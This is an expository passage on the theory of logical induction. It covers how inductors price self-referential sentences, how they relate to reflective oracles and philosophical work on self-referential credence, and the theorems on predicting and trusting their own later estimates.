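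Their theorem applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the theory can prove or refute. It concerns the difference between the average price of the first n sentences, each priced on its own day, and the fraction of them that are true. This difference has 0 as a limit point, meaning it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. For χₙ the average price tends to 0.8, so 0.8 is a limit point of the fraction that are true. If this fraction converges, it converges to 0.8. The theorem is also consistent with the fraction drifting between 0.7 and 0.9 forever, as long as it keeps coming back arbitrarily close to 0.8.

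Garrabrant and colleagues use another example to show why one cannot expect more in general. Take sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and let all the sentences in a block be true if a certain extremely distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd, with a different digit for each block. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each block is so much longer than all the earlier ones together that after a true block at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and after a false block at least 90% are false. The frequency of true sentences therefore never settles, even though 50% was a reasonable probability for each sentence.

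A stronger result holds for days that are far enough apart. Suppose a trader bets on χₙ only on selected days, with enough time between them to run the inductor's program and find out whether the last bet was right. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that the average difference between price and truth on those days tends to 0. The fraction of true sentences among those selected therefore converges to 0.8. The selected days are extremely rare because the inductor's program is so slow.

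### Self-fulfilling sentences

A sentence can also be defined so that assigning it a probability makes that probability correct. Let σₙ be true exactly when Pₙ(σₙ) > 0.5. If the inductor assigns σₙ probability 1, then σₙ is true, and if it assigns probability 0, then σₙ is false. The difficulty with σₙ is that both answers are correct.

The method of the last proof still excludes most prices. If σₙ cost 70 cents on infinitely many days, it would be a theorem on each of those days, and a trader could buy it for a profit of 30 cents. If it cost 30 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell it and keep the 30 cents. For large n the price must therefore be near 0, near 1, or extremely close to 0.5.

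The third possibility is that the prices stay near 0.5. They cannot be exactly 0.5 every day, because then every σₙ would be false and provability induction would push the prices towards 0. They would have to be sometimes just above 0.5 and sometimes just below, so that the fraction of true sentences kept returning to one half. The arguments above rule out none of the three possibilities. If prices rose whenever traders wanted to buy and fell whenever they wanted to sell, a small disturbance would send the price from 0.5 to one of the extremes, but the logical induction criterion depends only on the published prices and does not assume any such process.

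They also do not require the same answer every day. An inductor could price σₙ near 1 on even days and near 0 on odd days, and no trader would profit from trading σₙ on either kind of day. Two logical inductors over the same deductive process can therefore price their own versions of σₙ differently forever, and both sets of prices can be accurate.

In the algorithm, arbitrary details of the program determine the price of σₙ. Suppose the only trader buys a share of σₙ at 0.505 or above and sells one at 0.495 or below, with a gradual change in between. If the search tries a price of 0 first, the trader would sell a share for nothing and could not gain, so the search accepts 0, and σₙ is false. If it tries a price of 1 first, the trader would pay a dollar for a share and again could not gain, so the search accepts 1, and σₙ is true. With many traders, the price also depends on their order and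 weights.

The inductor has even more freedom with some quantities. If Xₙ is defined as the number the inductor expects Xₙ to be on day n, then any expectation between 0 and 1 is correct. The theorem on iterated expectations does not help in choosing one, since expectations of 0.2 and 0.9 both satisfy it.

*FixDT*, a post about what Garrabrant named "fixed-point decision theory", compares self-confirming beliefs to magic that works only for those who believe in it. In that theory, an agent chooses among such beliefs by how good their consequences would be. A logical inductor has no preferences about consequences, so it cannot choose this way.

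### Introspection with open intervals

The proof of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate also uses a sentence like χₙ. If some formula True held of exactly the true sentences, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that is true if and only if True does not hold of L, which is a contradiction. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a language could come closer to defining its own truth predicate by expressing the probabilities of its sentences instead of their truth.

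They add a symbol P for probability to the language and require the following for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The scheme thus makes the reasoner certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but never requires certainty about an exact value. The sentence χ, with threshold 0.8, must have probability exactly 0.8, because a lower probability would make the reasoner certain of χ and a higher one would make it certain that χ is false. Christiano and his co-authors proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the whole scheme, using an extension of Brouwer's theorem to functions whose values are sets. Both the proof and the escape from paradox depend on the inequalities being strict.

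This leaves the reasoner with an odd view of its own probability for χ. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 0.79 and 0.81, between 0.799 and 0.801, and so on for every positive margin. Yet it gives probability 0.8 to the probability being strictly below 0.8. It therefore treats the difference from 0.8 as possibly nonzero but smaller than every positive rational number.

The reasoner also doubts an instance of its own scheme, "if P(χ) < 0.8, then P('P(χ) < 0.8') = 1". It assigns probability 0.8 to the "if" part. It assigns probability 0 to the "then" part, because its actual probability for "P(χ) < 0.8" is 0.8 and the scheme makes the reasoner certain that this probability is not 1. The whole conditional therefore has a probability of only 0.2. Finally, no program can compute the reasoner's probability assignment, because it is coherent. The interval theorem for logical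 inductors is a computable counterpart of the scheme, but it holds only up to a shrinking tolerance.

### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces the tiny uncertainty about the threshold with randomness. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may flip coins and also consult the oracle. For programs that always output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds are needed.

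A program can try to contradict the oracle by asking whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.8, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes 20% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8, and the oracle may answer randomly in that case. Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that one reflective oracle can work for all such programs. They used it to model agents that reason about one another, and showed that the oracle's random answers can supply the randomness that players need in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

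The drawback of this solution is that no program can compute the oracle's odds, even roughly. If one could, a second program that uses no randomness could estimate how likely the oracle is to answer yes when asked whether this second program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5. It could then output 0 if a yes is likely and 1 if a yes is unlikely. Since the second program uses no randomness, it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, so the oracle has to answer with certainty, and either answer would be wrong.

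Self-fulfilling questions also have more than one consistent answer for oracles. Suppose a program outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers yes to the question of whether the program will probably output 1. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or yes half the time.

### Incoherent or unaware

Philosophers treat the same problem as a question about rationality. An agent considers a sentence C that is true exactly when her credence in C, her degree of belief in it, is below 0.5. By the earlier argument, she cannot both have coherent credences and be certain what they are. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that rationality may require her to be incoherent.

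One of his arguments is about accuracy. He measures the inaccuracy of a credence by the square of its distance from the truth value, and adds up the results for C and its negation. If the agent is coherent and has credence 0.5 in each, C is false and her total is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. Every other coherent choice gives a higher total. With credences of 0.4 in C and 0.6 in its negation, for example, C is true and the total is 0.72. But if she has credence 0.5 in C and credence 1 in its negation, C is false and her total is 0.25. The most accurate option is thus incoherent, since her credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1.5.

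A logical inductor cannot keep prices of 50 cents for χₙ and $1 for its negation, because a trader could sell one share of each for $1.50 and later pay out exactly $1. When the threshold in χₙ is 0.5, the inductor's prices for χₙ and its negation must therefore both approach 0.5. Its inaccuracy then approaches 0.5, twice that of Caie's agent. The inductor stays nearly coherent but loses exact knowledge of which side of the threshold its price is on.

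The ignorance this demands of a rational person is slight, though the demand may look strange. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to lower your probability, and if you become confident that it is false, to raise it. You may end up so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of 80% the scanner's reading will be on. Your ignorance is harder to defend if the friend shows you the reading as it changes.

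In *Self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) resists Caie's conclusion by changing how the agent compares possible credences. She suggests that the agent should judge their accuracy using its current credences. If adopting a credence would change whether C is true, that no longer counts in the credence's favour.

If an agent will buy or sell bets on C at odds that match her credence, a bookmaker who knows her credence can always choose the winning side, even if her credences are coherent. The sharp trader does the same with χₙ. Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should not bet with her credences in such cases. The definition of a logical inductor instead restricts the bookmakers by requiring their bets to vary continuously with the inductor's prices.

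*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. It adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves sentences like the liar neither true nor false, and some sentences then have only a range of probabilities. It also restates introspection with a truth predicate, so that it no longer leads to contradiction. One drawback is that a range does not determine a betting price. Another is that the axioms are complete only with the ω-rule, which lets one conclude that every number has a property from infinitely many separate proofs, one for each number, and no program can check a proof with infinitely many premises.

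Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such a sentence. A logical inductor cannot suspend judgment, because it must quote a price for χₙ every day and trade at that price.

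## Predicting its own later estimates

A logical inductor that prices φₙ on day n will price it again on day f(n), after much more computation. Its program determines that later price, so the inductor can estimate it today. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the difference between today's price and today's estimate of the later price goes to zero as n grows. For example, an inductor cannot keep pricing such sentences at 40 cents while expecting to price them at 50 cents later.

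### Averaging over possible evidence

For a reasoner who learns by observation, a similar result follows from the laws of probability. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's laboratory report will implicate Miss Scarlet. If it does, she will give probability 0.9 to Scarlet's being the murderer, and if it does not, 0.2. Her probability today must then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. In general, for any claim A and any evidence e,

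P(A) = P(A | e) × P(e) + P(A | not e) × P(not e),

where P(A | e) is the probability of A on the supposition that e is true. A Bayesian updates by conditioning: on learning e, she adopts P(A | e) as her new probability for A. The two conditional probabilities are therefore the ones she may hold tomorrow, and her present probability is their weighted average. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the extreme case, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Scarlet's guilt. She must be convinced already.

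The statistician Michael Goldstein argued in 1983 that coherence requires this averaging property even if nobody has specified how the person will revise her beliefs. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition, the Reflection Principle:

P(A | my later probability for A will be r) = r.

Reflection implies averaging, but not vice versa. Suppose someone thinks her later probability for A is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and that A is true exactly when it will be 0.1. Her present probability is 0.5, as averaging requires, but she expects her later self to be badly wrong.

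Both conditions have well-known counterexamples. Someone eating spaghetti tonight is almost certain that she is. She also knows that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and will think it no more likely that she ate spaghetti tonight than on any other evening. This is no reason to doubt it now. Similarly, someone about to take a drug that makes people believe they can fly should not start believing it in advance. The conditions are plausible only for later beliefs that a person reaches by reasoning well from at least as much information as she has now.

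### Changing one's mind by thinking

The detective has a list of possible reports, a probability for each, and a known response to each. An inductor may go from 0.4 to 0.9 without any such list, simply because it has computed for longer. The classical derivation also assumes exact probabilities, while an inductor's prices obey the laws of probability only approximately on any given day. A perfect Bayesian who knew the inductor's program would be certain of every later price, so she would have no range of possible prices to average over.

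In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Abram Demski compares logical induction with the views of Richard Jeffrey, who denied that every rational change of belief is an update by conditioning. Conditioning assumes that a person becomes certain of what she observes, and that her probabilities for other claims conditional on that observation stay the same. Jeffrey dropped both assumptions, along with the orthodox view's further assumption that beliefs change only through observation.

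If we drop only the assumption of certainty, we get Jeffrey updating. Suppose a woman sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% sure that it is red. She thinks the probability that it is her scarf is 0.9 if it is red and 0.3 if it is not. Her new probability that it is her scarf is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. If we drop the other two assumptions as well, almost any single change of mind is permissible. Demski's example is a person who doesn't know what she would think if she saw a convincing proof that P = NP, and would have to consider it carefully.

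The betting argument for conditioning assumes that the bookmaker knows in advance how the agent will respond to each observation. For a long computation, it may be that neither of them knows this. The corresponding argument for averaging assumes only that the bookmaker knows the agent's present price for A and her present estimate of her later price.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues finds each day's prices by searching for an approximate fixed point. We could describe the change from one day to the next as conditioning on a specially invented proposition, but Demski points out in the discussion of *Radical Probabilism* that we would have to find the fixed point first and then choose the proposition to fit. There can also be several fixed points, and the search takes one of them.

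### Today's price and the expected later price

Let f be a deferral function. For every efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables Xₙ with values between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)").

They call this theorem expected future expectations. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences it becomes

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)"),

which they call no expected net update. The left side is today's price of φₙ, and the right side is today's expectation of its price on day f(n).

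If f(n) = 2n, the later day for day 100 is day 200. Suppose that on day 100 the inductor assigns probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the price of φ₁₀₀ on day 200 being 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. It computes its expectation of that price from its current prices for the hundred sentences "P₂₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0", "P₂₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0.01" and so on up to "P₂₀₀(φ₁₀₀) > 0.99".

| Thresholds | Number of sentences | Price of each |
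|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.09 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.49 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 to 0.89 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 10 | 0 |

The prices add up to 10 + 30 + 10 = 50, so the expectation is 50/100, or 0.5. If the inductor follows the pattern by day 100, its price for φ₁₀₀ must also be near 0.5.

Suppose the price is 0.4 instead. A trader buys one share of φ₁₀₀ for 40 cents and sells a hundredth of a share of each of the hundred sentences for a total of 50 cents, leaving it with 10 cents in cash. The hundred pieces it sold amount to a promise to pay whatever φ₁₀₀ is priced at on day 200.

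On day 200 the trader sells its share of φ₁₀₀ and buys back the hundred pieces. If φ₁₀₀ now costs 90 cents, the first 90 of the hundred sentences are true, and the pieces also cost about 90 cents because the inductor is by then good at recognising its own current prices. If φ₁₀₀ has fallen to 10 cents, the trader receives 10 cents and pays about 10. Either way, it keeps about the original 10 cents. This doesn't depend on whether φ₁₀₀ is true, so the method works even for sentences that the axioms leave undecided.

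While the bet is open, the trader could at worst hold a worthless share and owe $1, a net loss of 90 cents after counting its cash. It limits its risk by waiting for one bet to close before opening another of full size. If a gap of 10 cents recurred on infinitely many days, the trader would make about 10 cents each time, except on the finitely many bets that sizeable errors in the inductor's introspection can spoil. It would therefore exploit the market. At a price of 0.6, the opposite trade would work. The same argument applies to other gaps, with a soft threshold to keep the trader's orders continuous.

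Garrabrant and colleagues start their proof on day f(n) and work backwards. Let Cₙ be one share of φₙ minus a claim that pays the day-f(n) price of φₙ.

1. On day f(n) the "later" price has become the current price. By the introspection theorem for expected prices, the market value of Cₙ on that day is close to 0. To apply that theorem, they rearrange the list so that φₙ is its entry for day f(n), and put a contradiction on the days that f skips.
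2. The inductor must already be able to refer to day f(n) on day n, when the number itself may be too long to write down. If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for instance, it has more than 2ⁿ binary digits. The sentences therefore contain the program for f and its input n. The theory proves that this description picks out the same day as the number does, so the value of Cₙ on day f(n) is still close to 0.
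3. A theorem called preemptive learning carries the result back to day n. It implies that if Cₙ has a value near 0 on some later day for every large n, its value on day n cannot differ from 0 by a fixed margin infinitely often.

In the example, the trader buys Cₙ for −10 cents on day 100 and sells it for about 0 on day 200.

### A price the inductor can foresee

If a logical inductor can predict the price it will later give a sentence, its current price must match that prediction in the limit. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its price on a later day f(n) is below 0.8. The result on paradoxical sentences implies that this later price approaches 0.8 as n grows. The inductor can learn this pattern in advance, so its day-n expectation of the later price also approaches 0.8, and therefore so does its day-n price for φₙ.

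The theorem holds for every deferral function. Once n is large enough, the inductor's estimates on day n of its prices for φₙ on days n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ are all close to its price for φₙ on day n. How large n must be may depend on the deferral function.

The theorem concerns the price that the program outputs when it runs correctly. A comment on *Radical Probabilism* points out that a logical inductor need not trust whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation. The drug case is similar. Forgetting does not arise in the same way, because the deductive process never removes a sentence from its list.

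### How much the price can still change

An inductor can be sure that its price for a sentence will change a great deal. Let φₙ be "the 2ⁿth decimal digit of π is a 7", and suppose that no fast program can predict these digits. For large n, a logical inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 10% on day n. If day f(n) is late enough for a program to compute the digit in the time available that day, the price will almost certainly be near 0 or near 1 by then. The expected later price still matches the current one, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

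The inductor can also be fairly sure of the direction of the change. In this example, it is 90% confident that the price will fall by about 10 cents. It gives the remaining 10% to a rise of about 90 cents, so the expected change is about zero.

The average actual change from Pₙ(φₙ) to P_f(n)(φₙ) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. This follows from two facts. Today's expectation of the later price matches today's price in the long run, and the theorem on how often sentences turn out to be true has a version for expectations. That version applies to later prices because each one is an output of the inductor's program, which the theory can determine.

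A Bayesian has no such guarantee if her hypotheses leave out the truth. Demski considers one who is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time and thinks these equally likely, although the coin is fair. After seeing one more head than tails, she gives the two-thirds hypothesis a probability of 2/3, and so gives heads a probability of 5/9 on the next toss. Heads would raise her probability for that hypothesis to 4/5 and tails would lower it to 1/2, so her expected probability after the toss is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3. Because the coin is fair, her probability after the toss will actually average 0.65.

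She always expects her later probabilities to average out to her present one. Yet her beliefs never settle, because the numbers of heads and tails become equal infinitely often, and after each tie the next toss moves her probability to 1/3 or 2/3. A logical inductor's probabilities cannot keep swinging like this, since a trader that bought low and sold high would exploit them.

### A prover that shows only one side

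Evidence may come from someone who wants to influence the reasoner. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on Read the Sequences, describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He may make only true statements, but he need not tell everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who considers only the stamp lets him raise her probability that the box contains a diamond. She should also consider that he chose to mention the stamp, and what he left out.

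The same problem arises in mathematics. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) is about whether a troll who chooses the order of proofs can manipulate a mathematician's beliefs. Suppose a Bayesian mathematician gives probability 1/2 to A, a sentence the axioms do not decide. Whether or not A is true, she also gives probability 1/2 to B, a theorem she has not yet seen proved. The troll proves "A implies B", which is true because B is a theorem. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4, so her probability for A falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. If he had proved B instead, her probability for A would have stayed at 1/2.

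With two more theorems of this kind, the troll can reduce the probability of A to 1/5 and then to 1/9. He can then raise it again by proving that "not A" implies other theorems, and he can repeat this forever. He never runs out of theorems if the mathematician's probabilities are computable. If she gave every theorem a probability above 1/2 given A, she would give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2 given A. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2, which is impossible.

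She could avoid this by conditioning on the fact that the troll showed her "A implies B", as the buyer should do with the blue stamp. If he shows it exactly when B is true, her probability for A should stay at 1/2. Suppose she ignores his rule and moves to 1/3 whenever he shows her the implication, but stays at 1/2 when he shows her nothing. Her later probabilities then average 5/12. Since her present probability is 1/2, she violates the averaging property, even though she has conditioned only on truths.

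Demski's presentation describes a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) that a troll cannot manipulate in this way. In the later discussion of *Radical Probabilism*, he calls it "a pretty dumb prior" and argues that any prior that avoids the problem will be similarly dumb. A comment on the presentation describes logical induction as untrollable but not exactly Bayesian.

Garrabrant and colleagues' definition allows any computable deductive process, including one that delays theorems favouring one side. The next theorem may even depend on the inductor's earlier prices, since these are computable too. No such process can keep the price of A moving back and forth between 1/9 and 8/9 for ever, because the price of every sentence converges.

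The theorem on later prices also protects against selective evidence when the selection follows a pattern. Suppose each φₙ has facts for and against it, but by day f(n) the deductive process has listed only facts in its favour. A naive reasoner might raise its probability from 0.5 on day n to 0.7 on day f(n) every time. A trader could then buy each φₙ at 50 cents and sell it at 70 without knowing anything about the subject, so a logical inductor's prices cannot follow this pattern indefinitely.

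The inductor can instead take account of how many favourable facts the process usually lists. Suppose the process lists two for half of the φₙ and four for the other half. The later price could then be 0.3 after two facts and 0.7 after four, which averages 0.5, so two facts in favour of φₙ would lower its price. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, on Gwern.net, reaches the same conclusion from a statistical model in which each argument is a data point. If a person knows that the data are censored, a weak argument for one side can rationally move her towards the other, because she would have expected a better one.

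This protection is weaker for a single question. A selective prover may move the price of A a long way before it settles, and there is no bound on how long settling takes. Since the axioms do not decide A, they do not determine where its price settles, and a different order of theorems may lead to a different value.

The inductor also has no defence against a prover that lists false sentences, because every listed sentence counts as true when traders' shares are valued. The prover must eventually list enough facts to determine the outputs of programs, including the inductor's own later prices. Otherwise, bets on those prices might never be settled, and the proof would fail at its first step.

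## Deferring to a later estimate

A reasoner's present price can match its expected later price even if the reasoner thinks the later price will be useless as a guide to the truth. Suppose an inductor prices φ at 0.5 today and is sure that its price on a certain later day will be either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The expected later price is then 0.5, the same as today's. The table shows three sets of beliefs the inductor could still have about how the later price is connected with the truth of φ.

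| Today's probability | Accurate | Unrelated | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ true, later price 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| φ true, later price 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| φ false, later price 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| φ false, later price 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected later price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| φ true, given a later price of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the accurate case the inductor expects to find out whether φ is true. In the unrelated case it expects to become certain for no good reason, as if by tossing a coin. In the inverted case, which comes from the 2017 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner is confident it will have time to compute the answer but will "react insanely" to it, moving its estimate to 0 if φ is true and to 1 if φ is false. The theorem on expected later prices allows all three cases, so trust in later estimates has to be a further condition.

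### Comparing only the cases that matter

A more general theorem excludes the unrelated and inverted cases. It compares today's estimate with the later one after multiplying both by a weight, which can pick out the cases where the later price is high. Let Xₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1, and let f be a deferral function. Let w be a sequence of weights between 0 and 1, where the weight for each day may depend continuously on the market's prices up to and including that day. Then Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

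Eₙ("Xₙ × w_f(n)") ≈ₙ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ) × w_f(n)").

"Logical Induction" calls this no expected net update under conditionals. The weight depends on the prices of day f(n), which the inductor does not yet know on day n, so the weight is itself a logically uncertain variable. If the weight is always 1, the formula reduces to the earlier theorem.

For the sentence φ in the table, let the weight be a soft threshold for "the later price of φ is above 0.9". The weight is 1 if the later price is 1 and 0 if the later price is 0. The right side of the formula is 0.5 in all three columns. The left side is today's probability that both φ is true and its later price is 1. This is 0.5 in the accurate case, 0.25 in the unrelated case and 0 in the inverted case, so only the accurate case satisfies the theorem.

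In the unrelated case, a trader could profit by paying 25 cents for a claim that pays the weight if φ is true, and selling for 50 cents a claim that pays the weight times the later price of φ. If φ costs nothing on day f(n), the weight is 0 and both claims are worthless. If φ costs $1, both claims cost about $1, and the trader sells the first and buys back the second. Either way, it keeps about 25 cents without having to find out whether φ is true. A logical inductor cannot offer this opportunity on infinitely many days.

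Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with bundles of goods. Suppose the inductor thinks it will later value a bundle at 80 cents, 90 cents or something well below 70 cents, and that the two high values are equally likely. Let the weight select the cases where the later estimate is above 70 cents. Given such a case, the inductor expects its later estimate to be 85 cents. The theorem implies that, under the same condition, it must also expect the bundle to be worth about 85 cents.

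### The self-trust theorem

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust applies this idea to the probability of a sentence. Let φₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and let pₙ be a rational probability for each day, which may depend continuously on prices up to day n. Let δₙ be any efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers, which need not shrink. Write αₙ for the soft threshold for "P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ" with a band of width δₙ, and 1(φₙ) for the variable that equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

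Eₙ("1(φₙ) × αₙ") ≳ₙ pₙ × Eₙ("αₙ").

Dividing by the expected weight gives a looser but more readable version:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The inductor's current probability for φ is at least about p, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p.

For example, suppose the inductor prices φ at 0.30. It gives probability 0.2 to a later price of 0.95 and probability 0.8 to a later price of 0.1375, which average 0.30. With p = 0.9 and a band of 0.02, the weight is 1 at 0.95 and 0 at 0.1375. The expected weight is therefore 0.2, and the right side of the theorem is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. So the inductor must give a probability of at least about 0.18 to φ being true and having the high later price. Dividing by 0.2 shows that its probability for φ, given the high later price, is at least about 0.9, even though it currently prices φ at only 0.30.

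Dividing by the expected weight is safe only if that weight is not too small. An error of 0.01 in the formula changes the conditional probability by 0.05 if the expected weight is 0.2, but by as much as 1 if it is 0.01. If the expected weight tends to 0, both sides of the theorem also tend to 0, so the theorem does not constrain the conditional probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues get the threshold form by weakening a principle of deductive logic, "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent and sufficiently strong theory can prove this principle about itself when φ is a contradiction. The weaker version replaces proof with high probability, and truth with a probability at least as high.

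### Why the threshold must be soft

It would be simpler to use a sharp condition instead of a weight. The theorem would then be

Pₙ("φₙ and P_f(n)(φₙ) ≥ pₙ") ≳ₙ pₙ × Pₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ) ≥ pₙ").

This is false for logical inductors. For each n, let φₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 0.5, and let pₙ be 0.5. Because φₙ is false whenever its later price is 0.5 or more, the theory refutes the sentence on the left for every n, so the price of that sentence tends to 0.

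The right side stays near 0.25 and so does not tend to 0. The sentence "P_f(n)(φₙ) ≥ 0.5" is equivalent to the negation of φₙ. The inductor expects its later price for φₙ to be about 0.5, so its price for φₙ on day n is also about 0.5. It therefore gives the negation a probability of about 0.5, which makes the right side about 0.5 × 0.5.

A good reasoner should not satisfy the sharp version either. On day f(n), the inductor cannot tell whether its price for φₙ is at least 0.5. If we suppose today that the price will be at least 0.5, we are using a fact that the later inductor lacks, and this fact implies that φₙ is false. Deferring to the later estimate would mean wrongly ignoring that fact. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call the sharp version "false and undesirable".

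The soft threshold limits how precisely the supposition can specify the later price. Suppose the inductor thinks the later price of φₙ is equally likely to be 0.4999, in which case φₙ is true, or 0.5001, in which case it is false. With p = 0.49 and a band of 0.02, the weight rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51. It is 0.495 at the lower of the two prices and 0.505 at the higher. The two sides of the theorem are

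- left: 0.5 × 0.495 = 0.2475;
- right: 0.49 × (0.5 × 0.495 + 0.5 × 0.505) = 0.245.

The inequality holds. The weight is almost the same whether φₙ is true or false, so it carries very little information about φₙ. A sharp condition would also cause no problems at 0.49, since both possible prices are above it. Problems arise at thresholds near 0.5, as the table shows for the same two prices and band width.

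| Threshold p | Weight at 0.4999 (φₙ true) | Weight at 0.5001 (φₙ false) | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.2475 | 0.245 |
| 0.499 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.0225 | 0.02495 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.00125 |

At thresholds of 0.499 and 0.5, the left side is slightly too small. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows any shortfall that tends to 0. As n grows, the later price gets closer to 0.5. If the two possible prices were 0.499999 and 0.500001, the inequality would hold at a threshold of 0.499, with 0.024975 on the left and 0.02495 on the right.

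At a threshold of 0.5, the left side is always 0, because φₙ is false whenever the weight is positive. The theorem holds there only because the right side also shrinks to 0. This happens however narrow the band is, since the later price eventually exceeds 0.5 by only a vanishing fraction of the band's width. The looser conditional version fails, because the probability of φₙ given a later price above 0.5 is 0.

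According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor therefore gives φₙ a very low probability if it supposes that φₙ's later price is exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 if it supposes that the price is extremely close to 0.5.

### How the proof works

The proof starts on day f(n), when the later price is the current price and anyone can calculate the weight αₙ from the price list.

1. By the introspection theorem for expected prices, the inductor's expectation of its own price for φₙ on day f(n) is close to that price. Multiplying both by αₙ keeps them close, because αₙ is at most 1.
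2. The weight can move inside the expectation. The variable "1(φₙ) × αₙ" equals the number αₙ times the truth value of φₙ in every consistent assignment, so its expectation on day f(n) is close to αₙ × P_f(n)(φₙ). This uses the version of provability induction for expectations.
3. The weight is positive only if the price is above pₙ. The price times the weight is therefore always at least pₙ times the weight, and the expectations on day f(n) must respect this in the limit.
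4. Together these steps give the inequality for day f(n): E_f(n)("1(φₙ) × αₙ") ≳ₙ pₙ × E_f(n)("αₙ").
5. Preemptive learning, the theorem that also carried the result on expected later prices back in time, gives the same inequality for day n. If the left side were too small by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could buy the left-hand claim and sell the right-hand one on day n, then close both bets on day f(n) at a profit.

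Suppose p = 0.9 and the band is 0.02. If the price of φₙ on day f(n) is 0.93, the weight is 1 and the two sides of that day's inequality are about 0.93 and 0.90. At a price of 0.91, the weight is ½ and the sides are about 0.455 and 0.45. At 0.85, the weight is 0 and both sides are about 0.

Moving the weight inside the expectation requires a weight that varies continuously with prices. Suppose φₙ is the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5" and that this price turns out to be 0.5001. A sharp weight, equal to 1 for prices of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, would be 1 here, so the weight times the price would be 0.5001. But φₙ is false, so "1(φₙ) × αₙ" is provably 0, and on such days the inductor eventually expects it to be near 0. This step of the proof needs the two values to be close, but they would differ by about a half.

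### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Philosophers study deference to many kinds of expert, including a better-informed person, the objective chances and one's own later self. A simple rule for deferring is to adopt probability r on the supposition that the expert's probability is r. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle applies this rule to one's later self. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the rule fails for modest experts, meaning those who are not certain what their own probabilities are.

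In one of their examples there are two possible situations, a and b. The expert's probability for a is 0.7 in situation a and 0.4 in situation b. The expert is modest because in either situation it thinks it might be in the other, where its probabilities would be different. A person who supposes that the expert's probability for a is 0.7 can infer that the situation is a. Her own probability for a should then be 1, but under the simple rule it would be 0.7.

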